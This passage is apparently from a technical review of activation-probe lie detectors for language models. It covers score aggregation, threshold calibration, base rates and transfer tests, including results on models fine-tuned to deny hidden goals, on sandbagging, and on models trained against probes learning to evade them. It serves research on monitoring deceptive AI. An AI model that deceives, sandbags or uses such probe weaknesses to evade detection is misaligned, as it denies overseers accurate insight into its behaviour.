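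Jansma tried the attack on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe, trained on 120 sentences, classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly. It handled "This sentence is written in English" well, but its scores on paradoxical self-referring sentences were scattered. Jansma offers this only as an illustration, and the logical result does not depend on the scores.

Allowing degrees of truth resolves only some liar paradoxes. If "This sentence is not true" has the value x, it must also have the value 1 − x, so x = ½ is consistent. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" has no consistent value. At any score below 0.5 it is fully true and should score 1, and at any other score it is fully false and should score 0. A probe with a threshold also turns a graded score into a yes-or-no verdict in this way.

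The argument doesn't apply to belief, because a model can believe something false or fail to believe something true. Suppose a probe reports whether the model believes a sentence, and the sentence is "The probe reports that the model does not believe this". If the model doesn't believe the sentence and the probe reports that, the sentence is true. If the model believes it and the probe reports that, the sentence is false. The probe is right in both cases, even though the model fails to believe a truth in the first and believes a falsehood in the second.

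The contradiction returns if the model can predict the probe's output and adjusts its belief to match. The model then believes the sentence exactly when the probe classifies it as disbelieved, so the probe is always wrong about that sentence. This would require the model to have accurate knowledge of its own probe, and the error would be guaranteed only for a sentence about the probe, not for a claim that a safe was empty.

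## Setting thresholds and reading scores as probabilities

A probe whose scores follow the model's beliefs can still misclassify responses. To flag a response, the user needs a rule that combines its token scores into one number, and a threshold for that number. Published studies have made errors at both steps. Reading the final number as the probability of a lie requires a further step that few researchers take.

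### Combining the token scores

For a response with n token scores s_t, these are the main rules:

- **Mean:** average all the scores.
- **Maximum:** take the highest score.
- **Top-k:** average the k highest scores, wherever they occur.
- **Highest window:** average every run of T neighbouring tokens and take the highest average.

Other versions are smoother. Kramár and colleagues tested the highest value of a moving average, e_t = ½s_t + ½e_{t−1}, in which each older token counts half as much as the next. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* includes a mean that gives high-scoring tokens more weight.

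The rules can disagree completely about which response looks most deceptive. Here are four invented replies of 100 tokens each:

| Reply | Mean | Maximum | Top 5 | Highest 5-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Five-token lie at 3, everything else at 0 | 0.15 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B. Honest, with five full stops at 4, 20 tokens apart, and the rest at 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| C. Honest account of a fraud, every token at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
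| D. False throughout, every token at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean puts the short lie in A below both honest replies. The maximum and the top-5 average put B's full stops above everything else. Only the window ranks both lying replies above both honest ones, and it does so because its length happens to match the lie in A. With a window of 40 tokens, A scores 0.375 and drops below C. (Position-specific baselines would remove B's spikes before any rule was applied.)

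#### How a mean loses a short lie

Gupta and colleagues pass on a warning from Parrack and colleagues (2025) that averaging over a response can leave a localised lie "washed out" by the honest text around it. How quickly this happens depends on the noise. Suppose a lie of m tokens raises each of their scores by δ, and honest scores vary with standard deviation σ. The lie raises the mean of n tokens by mδ/n. If the noise is independent from token to token, the mean itself varies by σ/√n, so the lie stands out by

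z = mδ / (σ√n)

standard deviations. With m = 5, δ = 3 and σ = 1, z is 1.5 in a reply of 100 tokens and 0.75 in one of 400.

Tokens in a real reply share a topic and a prompt, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and averaging doesn't cancel this shared variation. If every pair of honest scores in a reply has a correlation of 0.1, z is about 0.45 at 100 tokens and 0.12 at 400. Quadrupling the length therefore reduces z by nearly three quarters, compared with half when scores are independent. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025), which averages token scores to reward good reasoning, derives the same two rates. The signal from a small informative group of tokens shrinks as 1/√n under independent noise and as 1/n under positive correlation.

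Averaging over a reply weakens the signal only when the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tested logistic-regression probes on two unfamiliar deception sets combined. The probe that averaged over the reply reached an AUROC of 0.722, while the one that read only the last token reached 0.571. The order reversed for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, where the replies shared a template and usually differed only in the final word. On unfamiliar maths examples, the best probe (0.879) read the last token, and the two averaging probes came last. The paper did not test taking the maximum score or using a window of tokens.

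*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* compared several ways of combining per-token scores. The mean and two kinds of weighted mean worked best overall, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. The maximum and a 40-token window did almost as well on one set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may determine the stakes. For hallucinations in long answers, however, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that taking maxima beat averaging in all six conditions, by between 0.01 and 0.12. That detector learns many features and takes the maximum of each one separately, so the maxima can come from different tokens, which isn't possible with a single linear probe.

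Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens made little difference, but they did not compare mean and maximum scores. For a one-sentence lie in a long report, there is an arithmetic reason to use a window of about one sentence, but no published test on deception probes confirms that choice.

### How a maximum multiplies false alarms

A rule that flags a response whenever any token crosses the threshold gives every honest token a chance to cause a false alarm. If each honest token crosses with probability q, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one crossing in n tokens is

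1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a reply is flagged when any of its tokens scores above the threshold. If 1% of honest tokens do so, independently of one another, an honest reply of 300 tokens has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95% chance of being flagged. A threshold that looks strict on a token display would therefore flag nearly every honest reply of a few paragraphs. To flag only 1% of such replies, the threshold would have to be high enough that only about one honest token in 30,000 exceeded it.

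Correlation between token scores lowers the false alarm rate per reply. If tokens always cross the threshold in blocks of ten, a 300-token reply has only 30 independent chances of a false alarm, and the rate is 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%. If all 300 tokens cross together or not at all, it is 1%. The average number of honest tokens above the threshold is three per reply in every case, but correlation concentrates them in fewer replies.

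The degree of correlation can be estimated from a set of honest replies. If 40% of 300-token honest replies contain a token above the 1% threshold, they behave like replies with ln(0.6)/ln(0.99), or about 51, independent tokens. A simpler method is to take the maximum score in each honest reply and set the threshold from those maxima. But this threshold is valid only for replies of similar length. One that flags 1% of honest 50-token replies will flag up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of honest replies ten times as long, if the tokens are independent.

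Kramár and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results show how much the rule for combining token scores can shift the balance between misses and false alarms. Their linear probe missed 63.32% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and flagged 8.20% of harmless conversations about security when it averaged the token scores. Using the highest moving average instead reduced misses to 5.41% but raised false alarms to 75.41%. One of their non-linear probes, which adds up the highest token score from each of 20 learned directions, missed none of the attacks hidden in very long prompts but flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts. On short prompts, the same probe flagged about 1% of ordinary traffic.

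False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If a monitor classifies each reply separately with an actual false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 50 honest replies. The chance is higher for an agent that works for hours, because it produces many more replies.

### A threshold set on tokens and used on responses

The best-known result for the instructed-pairs probe depended on a mismatch of this kind. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description, they could reproduce that figure only by copying a step in the released code that differed from the description.

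The described method scores each honest calibration response by its mean token score and sets the threshold so that 1% of those means exceed it. The released code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the calibration responses, and then compared it with the means of new responses. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this step, the probe's true positive rate fell from 96% to 73.2% on the Roleplaying data, in which the model plays characters with a reason to lie.

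The correction doesn't affect the ranking of responses, so the AUROC of 0.964 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the same data is unchanged. It does change the claim that someone deploying the probe would rely on, which is how many lies it catches at a stated false alarm rate.

#### Why pooling can make the threshold too low

Pooling made the probe look better, which may seem odd. Single-token scores vary more than averages, so their 99th percentile should usually be higher, and a higher threshold catches fewer lies. An invented example shows how the 99th percentile of token scores can instead be lower than that of mean scores.

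In a hypothetical set of 100 honest responses, 97 have 200 tokens each, with token scores centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The other three are two-token replies, such as a bare "Yes.", with mean scores of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The short replies contribute only six of the 19,406 tokens, so they barely affect the 99th percentile of the pooled token scores, which sets the threshold at about 0.70. The long replies all have means very close to 0, but the means of the three short replies are far above the threshold, so the probe flags 3% of honest responses while its stated false positive rate is 1%.

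The short replies make up 0.03% of the tokens but 3% of the verdicts. To flag only one of the 100 responses, the threshold must lie between 2.0 and 2.2. This correct threshold misses a lying response with a mean score of 1.5, which the pooled threshold would catch.

Cooney and colleagues do not give this or any other cause for the fall. The corrected threshold caught fewer lies, so it must have been higher than the old one. The 96% therefore came with a false positive rate above 1% on the calibration data, meaning that more than 1% of the honest responses had mean scores above the old threshold. Short, high-scoring replies could have caused this, and anyone with the scores could check by plotting response means against length.

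#### Why pooling can make the threshold too high

Now suppose all 100 honest responses have 200 tokens each, with independent scores centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 99th percentile of the pooled token scores is 2.33. The response means have a standard deviation of 1/√200, or 0.07, so their 99th percentile is about 0.16. If lying responses average 1, essentially all of them score above the correct threshold of 0.16 but below the pooled threshold of 2.33, so a researcher who used the pooled threshold would report that a nearly perfect probe had failed.

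#### Getting the threshold right

Both errors disappear if the threshold comes from the same kind of number that it will judge:

1. Collect honest responses that resemble those the probe will monitor, and keep them out of training and testing.
2. Score each one with the exact rule used for verdicts, including which tokens to skip.
3. Sort the response scores and choose the value that the permitted share exceeds.
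4. Measure the false positive rate on fresh honest responses, and report it next to the intended one.

If the threshold is the highest of 100 honest response scores, the true false positive rate on similar responses could plausibly be anything from 0.03% to 3.6% (a 95% interval). If it is the tenth highest of 1,000, the range is about 0.5% to 1.7%. Replications can therefore differ widely even when they follow a correct procedure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also noted that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies caught.

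A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe performs well at a particular threshold, because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* had an average AUROC of about 0.92 but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate.

### The same threshold on different text

A threshold depends on the calibration data as well as the probe. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), uses the term calibration transfer for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false positive rate on new kinds of harmless traffic. Real users' prompts can differ a lot from curated instructions, so a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on curated instructions may give a much higher rate on real prompts.

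Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds for their deception probes on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and replies that contains little of the fiction, role-play and talk of fraud that cause false alarms. A threshold can be too high or too low even when the probe usually scores deceptive responses above honest ones. On lies instilled by fine-tuning, for example, their instructed-pairs probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52.

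Many researchers skip calibration and use a cut-off of 0.5 on the output of a logistic regression. Moustafa and colleagues did this on four parts of Liars' Bench. These are the results for one logistic probe, on a layer about two thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 24B:

| Test set | AUROC | Lies flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, made under instruction | 0.84 | 99% |
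| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 76% |
| Denials of knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% |
| Denials of hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0% |

The cut-off has no fixed meaning, since it flags nearly everything in one set of lies and nothing in another. The share of lies caught can also mislead when read on its own. In the second row, the probe caught 76% of the lies, but its AUROC was 0.31, so it probably flagged an even larger share of the honest answers.

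The best threshold also shifts between datasets for other classifiers. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets absent from training, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Using 0.5 everywhere lowered F1 on one dataset by 17 points. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise correct medical answers in textbook prose and tested them on the same facts rewritten as clinical notes, patients' questions and internet slang. AUROC, which measures ranking, fell by only about 0.10 on average, but for one model the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

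### Why a logistic output is not the probability of a lie

Logistic regression turns a score into a number between 0 and 1:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sigmoid converts the score of 3.5 at "empty" in "The safe was already empty" to 0.97. At best, this means that 97% of training activations with similar scores were labeled "deceptive", not that there is a 97% chance the model is lying. For an instructed-pairs probe, examples get that label because the model was instructed to deceive, and half of the training examples have it.

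Even this more modest reading may be wrong, because the penalty on large weights and the amount of training both affect how extreme the outputs are. Doubling every raw score would turn a probability of 0.97 into 0.999.

There is also no obvious way to combine token scores into a probability for a whole response. The five scores in that sentence are −1, 1, 0, 2.5 and 3.5. Averaging the scores and then applying σ gives 0.77. Applying σ to each score and then averaging gives 0.68. Treating the five outputs as independent probabilities of a lie gives a probability of 0.9998 that the sentence contains at least one. The last figure is the most misleading, because the five tokens come from the same sentence and their scores are far from independent.

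#### Checking and correcting the probabilities

Probabilities are calibrated if, among all the responses that receive a probability of 0.7, about 70% are lies. A reliability diagram tests this. The researcher sorts responses into bins by predicted probability and plots the observed share of lies in each bin against the average prediction. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Here is an invented example with 100 responses:

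| Average prediction | Responses | Lies | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 |

The predictions are too extreme at both ends. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the responses:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.1| + 0.2 × |0.4 − 0.5| + 0.3 × |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.16

Mishra and colleagues treat ECE values below 0.05 as good, but the ECE depends on how the examples are binned. Merging the first two rows lowers it to 0.12 because their errors partly cancel. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) recommends bins with equal numbers of examples for this reason.

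The usual correction is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, α and β, on labelled responses that the probe has not seen:

p = σ(αs + β)

With α = 0.5 and β = −1, for instance, a response score of 3.5 becomes 0.68 instead of 0.97. As long as α is positive, the ranking stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any step function that never decreases as the score rises, but it needs more data. In the medical study, the average ECE was 0.341 for raw outputs, 0.234 after isotonic regression and 0.135 after Platt scaling, which is still far above 0.05. Each correction was fitted on only about 100 examples, so isotonic regression probably fitted noise.

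A well-calibrated detector can still fail to separate lies from honest responses. If half of all responses are lies, a detector that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. In *HalluScan* (2026), the best-calibrated hallucination detector had an ECE of 0.083 but an AUROC of only 0.527, while another had an AUROC of 0.638 but an ECE of 0.372. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a lie, 0 for an honest response), penalises both poor calibration and poor separation, so it is a better single measure.

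#### When the share of lies changes

Calibration holds only for the mix of lies and honest responses used to fit it. If π was the share of lies in that mix and the share in use is π′, Bayes' rule says to replace β by

β′ = β + log(π′ / (1 − π′)) − log(π / (1 − π))

When the share of lies falls from half of responses to one in 1,000, β falls by 6.9. If a score of 3.5 correctly indicated a 97% chance of a lie on a balanced set of responses, the same score would indicate a 3.2% chance at the lower rate. A response would need a score of 6.9, rather than 0, to have a 50% chance of being a lie.

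This adjustment assumes that the distributions of scores for lies and for honest responses have not changed. If the lies are of a different kind, or the honest text includes more fiction, changing β alone may not correct the probabilities, and the researcher needs new labelled data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* plotted reliability curves for six datasets. Most lay above the diagonal, which means the probes underestimated the stakes, but by different amounts. The paper's monitoring system therefore treats the median score, rather than 0.5, as the point of greatest uncertainty.

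#### What published measurements show

Some probes give good probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's forecast would be right. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that truth probes were calibrated on certain question-answering tasks, and used them to choose which answers to keep. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a probe for hallucinated responses had an ECE of 0.073 and a token-level detector had 0.101. Averaging their outputs reduced the ECE to 0.037, because the two erred in different directions.

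All of these figures are for whole answers, and none is for lies. Very few calibration measurements have been published for per-token scores, and essentially none for per-token deception scores. *Grounding Probes* assessed even its token-level detector on response scores, and the main token-level results of Min and colleagues don't measure calibration either. A colour scale from 0% to 100% on a deception display therefore has no published support.

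Measuring token calibration would require choosing which event the probability refers to. At the same token, "this word makes the claim false" and "the reply has contained a lie by now" have different true frequencies. Tokens that belong to lies are also very rare, which can make ECE misleading. If replies are 100 tokens long and one in 1,000 contains a five-token lie, then one token in 20,000 is part of a lie. A detector that outputs 0 for every token would have an ECE of only 0.00005 despite detecting no lies. It is more useful to measure how often tokens with high predicted probabilities belong to lies.

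### When lies are rare

Most test sets contain about as many lies as honest responses, but deployed models presumably lie much less often than that. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is a lie, and that a probe achieves the corrected figures for the Roleplaying data, catching 73.2% of lies with 1% false alarms. Among 100,000 responses:

- 100 are lies, and the probe flags about 73 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the probe flags 999 of them.

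Of the 1,072 flags, 73 are correct, or about 7%. The same calculation for other shares of lies gives:

| Share of responses that are lies | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% |

If one statement in 1,000 is a lie, catching 96% of lies, the original figure, would raise the share of correct flags only from 7% to 9%, and only if the false positive rate really were 1%. If the false positive rate were 3%, as in the example with the two-token replies, 3% of flags would be correct.

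Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half of the flags to be correct, the probe could flag only about one honest response in 1,400. A researcher would need roughly 4,100 honest responses to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, even if the probe flagged none of them.

Checking every flagged response with a second detector can have the same effect. If that detector also catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses, and its errors are independent of the probe's, 84% of the responses that both flag would be lies. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because honest text that resembles deception may trigger both detectors. If the second detector flags half of the honest responses that the probe flagged, about 10% of the responses that both flag would be lies.

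Kramár and colleagues built a two-stage system that uses the probe's classification when its score is clearly high or clearly low and passes the cases in between to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The system was built to recognise harmful requests, which a reader can often identify from the text. When a model lies about a hidden goal, the text may contain no evidence that a second model could use to detect the lie.

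Whether 7% is too low depends on what happens after a response is flagged. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes were meant to block misuse in a public product, weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. False alarms do much less harm when an investigator only has to read the flagged transcripts. If missing a lie is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review, a response is worth reviewing whenever its probability of being a lie exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. The response that scored 3.5, with a recalibrated probability of 3.2%, would then be worth reviewing, even though about 97 in 100 responses with that probability would not be lies.

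## Checking the probe on new kinds of lie and new models

A threshold is valid only for the kinds of lie and honest text used to set it. Someone who monitors a model rarely knows in advance what it will lie about, so the probe also needs testing on lies not used to build it.

### Running a transfer test

1. Fit the probe, then choose its layer, its rule for combining token scores and its threshold, using only the original data. Record which sign means "deceptive".
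2. Freeze all of these, along with the averages used to rescale the activations. Rescaling with averages from the new data would shift the threshold.
3. Score lies and honest replies that differ from the original data in one respect, such as the type of lie, the source of the text or the model.
4. For each new set, report the AUROC, the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies flagged.
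5. Train a fresh probe on part of the new set and test it on the rest.

The fresh probe helps to explain a failure:

| Frozen probe | Fresh probe | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC near 0.5 | High AUROC | The activations separate the two classes, but along another direction |
| AUROC well below 0.5 | High AUROC | The frozen weights follow something whose link to lying has reversed |
| High AUROC, poor balanced accuracy | High AUROC | The ranking carried over and the threshold did not |
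| AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC near 0.5 | That layer holds no linear signal, or the labels are bad |

A probe trained on the new set may succeed by using a cue found only in that set, so its score is an upper bound, not a target.

A probe's weights can't be reused on a model whose activations have a different length. For a new model, researchers instead fit new weights using the same method and the same kind of training data. Both Cooney and colleagues and *Telling FIBS* did this even for fine-tuned versions of a single model. Their results on those models therefore show whether the method transfers, but give little evidence about whether a probe built before fine-tuning still works afterward.

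### One general probe or several matched ones

The default instructed-pairs probe transfers unevenly. On Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the model must convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.374 on the part of MASK that covers known facts. On that part of MASK, the probe scored an honest reply higher than a lie in nearly two thirds of pairs. Lack of signal can't explain this, because newly trained probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten test sets.

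The choice of training instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance on Gemma and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers therefore wrote new pairs of instructions. Twenty-three came from a list of types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, with a few harmless types as controls. Another 34 varied the phrasing.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten test sets | Gain |
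|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 | |
| One general probe, chosen on a few held-out examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best matched probe for each test set | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The pressure instructions raised the AUROC on known facts to 0.697, and the concealment instructions raised the AUROC on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) from 0.518 to 0.657. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it.

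The gain of 0.108 is optimistic because the researchers chose each matched probe by its score on the test set itself, and they acknowledge this by calling the gain an oracle result. If 23 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70 and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.03, the best would appear to score about 0.76 by luck. Real probes make correlated errors on the same replies, which reduces this effect, and luck can't explain a rise from 0.374 to 0.697. On synthetic data where the type of deception was known beforehand, matched probes often but not always beat the default one.

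Cooney and colleagues tested the more varied instructions on their own set of models and found no general benefit. Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

### When the ranking reverses

An informal experiment published online in 2026 produced the clearest reversals. It used three datasets released with the original instructed-pairs probe: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. For each of five small models (1 to 9 billion parameters), the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 cross-dataset tests.

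Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging did worst:

| Model | AUROC | AUROC with the sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

Leaving these five out, the remaining 25 tests average 0.52, so the trouble isn't confined to one pair of datasets.

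A probe can reverse in this way without any change in how the model represents lying. Suppose the score is L + 2C, where L is 1 for a lie and C is 1 if the reply has a certain stylistic feature, and both are otherwise 0. If only the lies have the feature in the training data, lies score 3 and honest replies score 0. If only the honest replies have it in the new data, lies score 1 and honest replies score 2, so the AUROC is 0. Flipping the sign would raise the AUROC on the new data to 1, but the probe would then be detecting the absence of the feature, and it would rank the original lies below the original honest replies.

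Choosing the sign also requires labels from the new data. When the true AUROC is 0.2, five independent pairs of one lie and one honest reply give the right sign about 94% of the time. At 0.4, they do so only 68% of the time. Few labels are needed, but someone monitoring a deployed model has no labelled lies of an unknown kind. If the traffic contains some lies that score above honest replies and others that score below them, no single sign will work.

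The role-play data is free conversation and the sandbagging data is multiple-choice answers, so format may well be the feature responsible. Even on the smallest model, a probe trained on the sandbagging data separated it almost perfectly, which also suggests a shortcut. Llama 3.3 70B had written all the replies, so the text was off-policy for the five models. These findings don't contradict the original results on the 70B model, which came from probes trained on other data.

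Reversals also occur with larger models and on-policy text. After the lie-detection contest it entered in July 2026, EleutherAI ran five of its linear probes on 28 datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but ranked lies below honest replies on at least one, by a statistically significant margin. EleutherAI thinks the probes pick up real signals whose relation to lying changes with the setting. The toy example above fits that description, but a signal unrelated to lying would fit it too.

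### Which directions carry over

A probe that fails on new data may still contain a part that works. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* looked for that part in Llama 3.1 8B. Principal components are perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation among activations as possible. If the columns of V are a chosen few of them, each of length 1, then

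h′ = V Vᵀ h

keeps only the part of the activation along those components. Probes trained on such projections nearly matched probes trained directly on the new data, across three held-out deception datasets.

This shows that a good subset of components exists, but a user still has to find it. The researchers had a language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast looked like deception in general. Training on the components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the ideal one on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. For example, if the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.60 and the ideal one 0.90 on both tests, the new probe would reach about 0.83 on insider trading and 0.68 on sandbagging. The components that transferred seemed to encode a more abstract form of the contrast that the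 others encoded.

Sandbagging is also hard for other detectors to catch. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the detectors Anthropic fine-tuned on lies from 12 settings, those trained on other lies could hardly detect sandbagging. However, training on denials of the ability to read pictures made of text characters helped to detect deliberately bad chess. Superficial similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did, and combining more datasets didn't improve transfer.

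In *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), by contrast, probes trained on instructions to pretend to be dishonest consistently exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 on a game of hidden roles, even when they scored only the deceptive statement and not the reasoning before it. But the players who lie are usually those assigned to be impostors, so a probe that detected the assignment would also do well. The result is therefore better evidence about prompted lies than about unprompted ones.

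### Prompted lies on more capable models

Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They built a new version of each trainable detector for every model and tested it on their Varied Deception set. Besides the instructed-pairs probe, they used three other detectors:

- **The Did-You-Lie probe** reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" after the question "Did you lie in the last message?".
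- **The unrelated-questions classifier** uses no activations. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
- **The reasoning judge** is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning but not the system prompt.

All four tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Some models were far from the trend. The instructed-pairs probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters but 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, which had the highest capability score of the 31 models. The Did-You-Lie probe reached only 0.68 on Gemma 4 31B, where the instructed-pairs probe reached 0.95.

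These results are evidence against the concern that lies are harder for probes to detect in more capable models, at least when a prompt induces the lie. They don't show that lying itself becomes easier to detect, because every lie in the set follows a prompt that encourages it, and a more capable model may represent that prompt more clearly.

### Lies instilled by fine-tuning

The picture changes on the organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained to keep a secret and deny it. These are medians, with the results on prompted lies for the same base models:

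| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-pairs probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected the lies by reading the same reasoning.

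#### What the gap between the metrics shows

The instructed-pairs probe scored a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but flagged lies only 4 percentage points more often than honest answers. Its threshold, set on ordinary instruction-following replies, must therefore have been in the wrong place.

A rough calculation shows how much the threshold cost. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best balanced accuracy at any threshold is

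Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For an AUROC of 0.75, this gives 0.68. So of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52, about half comes from a poorer ranking (0.85 to 0.68) and half from a misplaced threshold (0.68 to 0.52). The Did-You-Lie probe had the same AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65, close to the best possible, so its threshold carried over much better.

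Setting a new threshold would recover only the second half of the loss, and would require honest answers to similar questions from a model known to have no secret. A balanced accuracy of 0.68 would still be far too low to support a confident claim about what one model believes.

#### Whether the cause is the training

The organisms differ from the prompted liars in two ways: they were fine-tuned to lie, and their lies are about the model itself. To separate these factors, Cooney and colleagues gave the base Qwen 3.5 27B a system prompt that stated the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing. The instructed-pairs probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it fails on this kind of denial even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its weakness on the trained organisms does seem to come from the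 fine-tuning. The comparison covers only one secret and one base model.

The researchers trained these organisms to deny a secret in conversation, not to defeat a probe. Training a model against a probe can change what the probe's score means, because the model may become honest or may learn to evade the detector (Cundy and Gleave, 2025, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*).

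### Follow-up questions and contrast scores

Four months after Cooney and colleagues, *Telling FIBS* reported much better results on seven of the same kinds of organism, plus its own Bird Labs organism. Its probes judge a denial through an added question, "Did you respond truthfully?". The researchers fill in the answer "Yes." and score it, do the same with "No.", and subtract:

c = s(Yes) − s(No)

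If the model has just lied, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is a confession, so c should be high. If it told the truth, c should be low. Anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels, as in this invented example:

| Earlier reply | Score at "Yes" | Score at "No" | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, about cooking | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Honest, about a fraud | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Lie, about cooking | 1 | −1 | 2 |

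The score at "Yes" alone would rank the honest account of the fraud as the most deceptive. The contrast score ranks the lie first because the topic affects the scores in both columns. The contrast score would not remove an effect that differs between the two answers, such as a tendency for agreement to score higher after certain questions.

Apollo Research had already found that its probe on follow-up answers gave the best separation of any it trained, nearly perfect on all its datasets. The results of such probes depend somewhat on the question asked. Cooney and colleagues got a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 when they asked about lying and 0.79 when they asked about honesty or truthfulness. In *Telling FIBS*, changing the question changed the AUROC on sabotage by up to 0.33 for the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 for those with at least 9 billion parameters.

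#### Results on eight organisms

*Telling FIBS* deleted the reasoning, then compared an organism's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The linear probe here averages the outputs of separate probes at six layers. The axial probe is the small transformer from the Bird Labs test. The self-report column shows how much more probable "No" is than "Yes" as the model's answer to the follow-up question, and doesn't use a probe.

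| Organism | Linear | Axial | Self-report | Axial, with an example in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Contextual optimism | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invented citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
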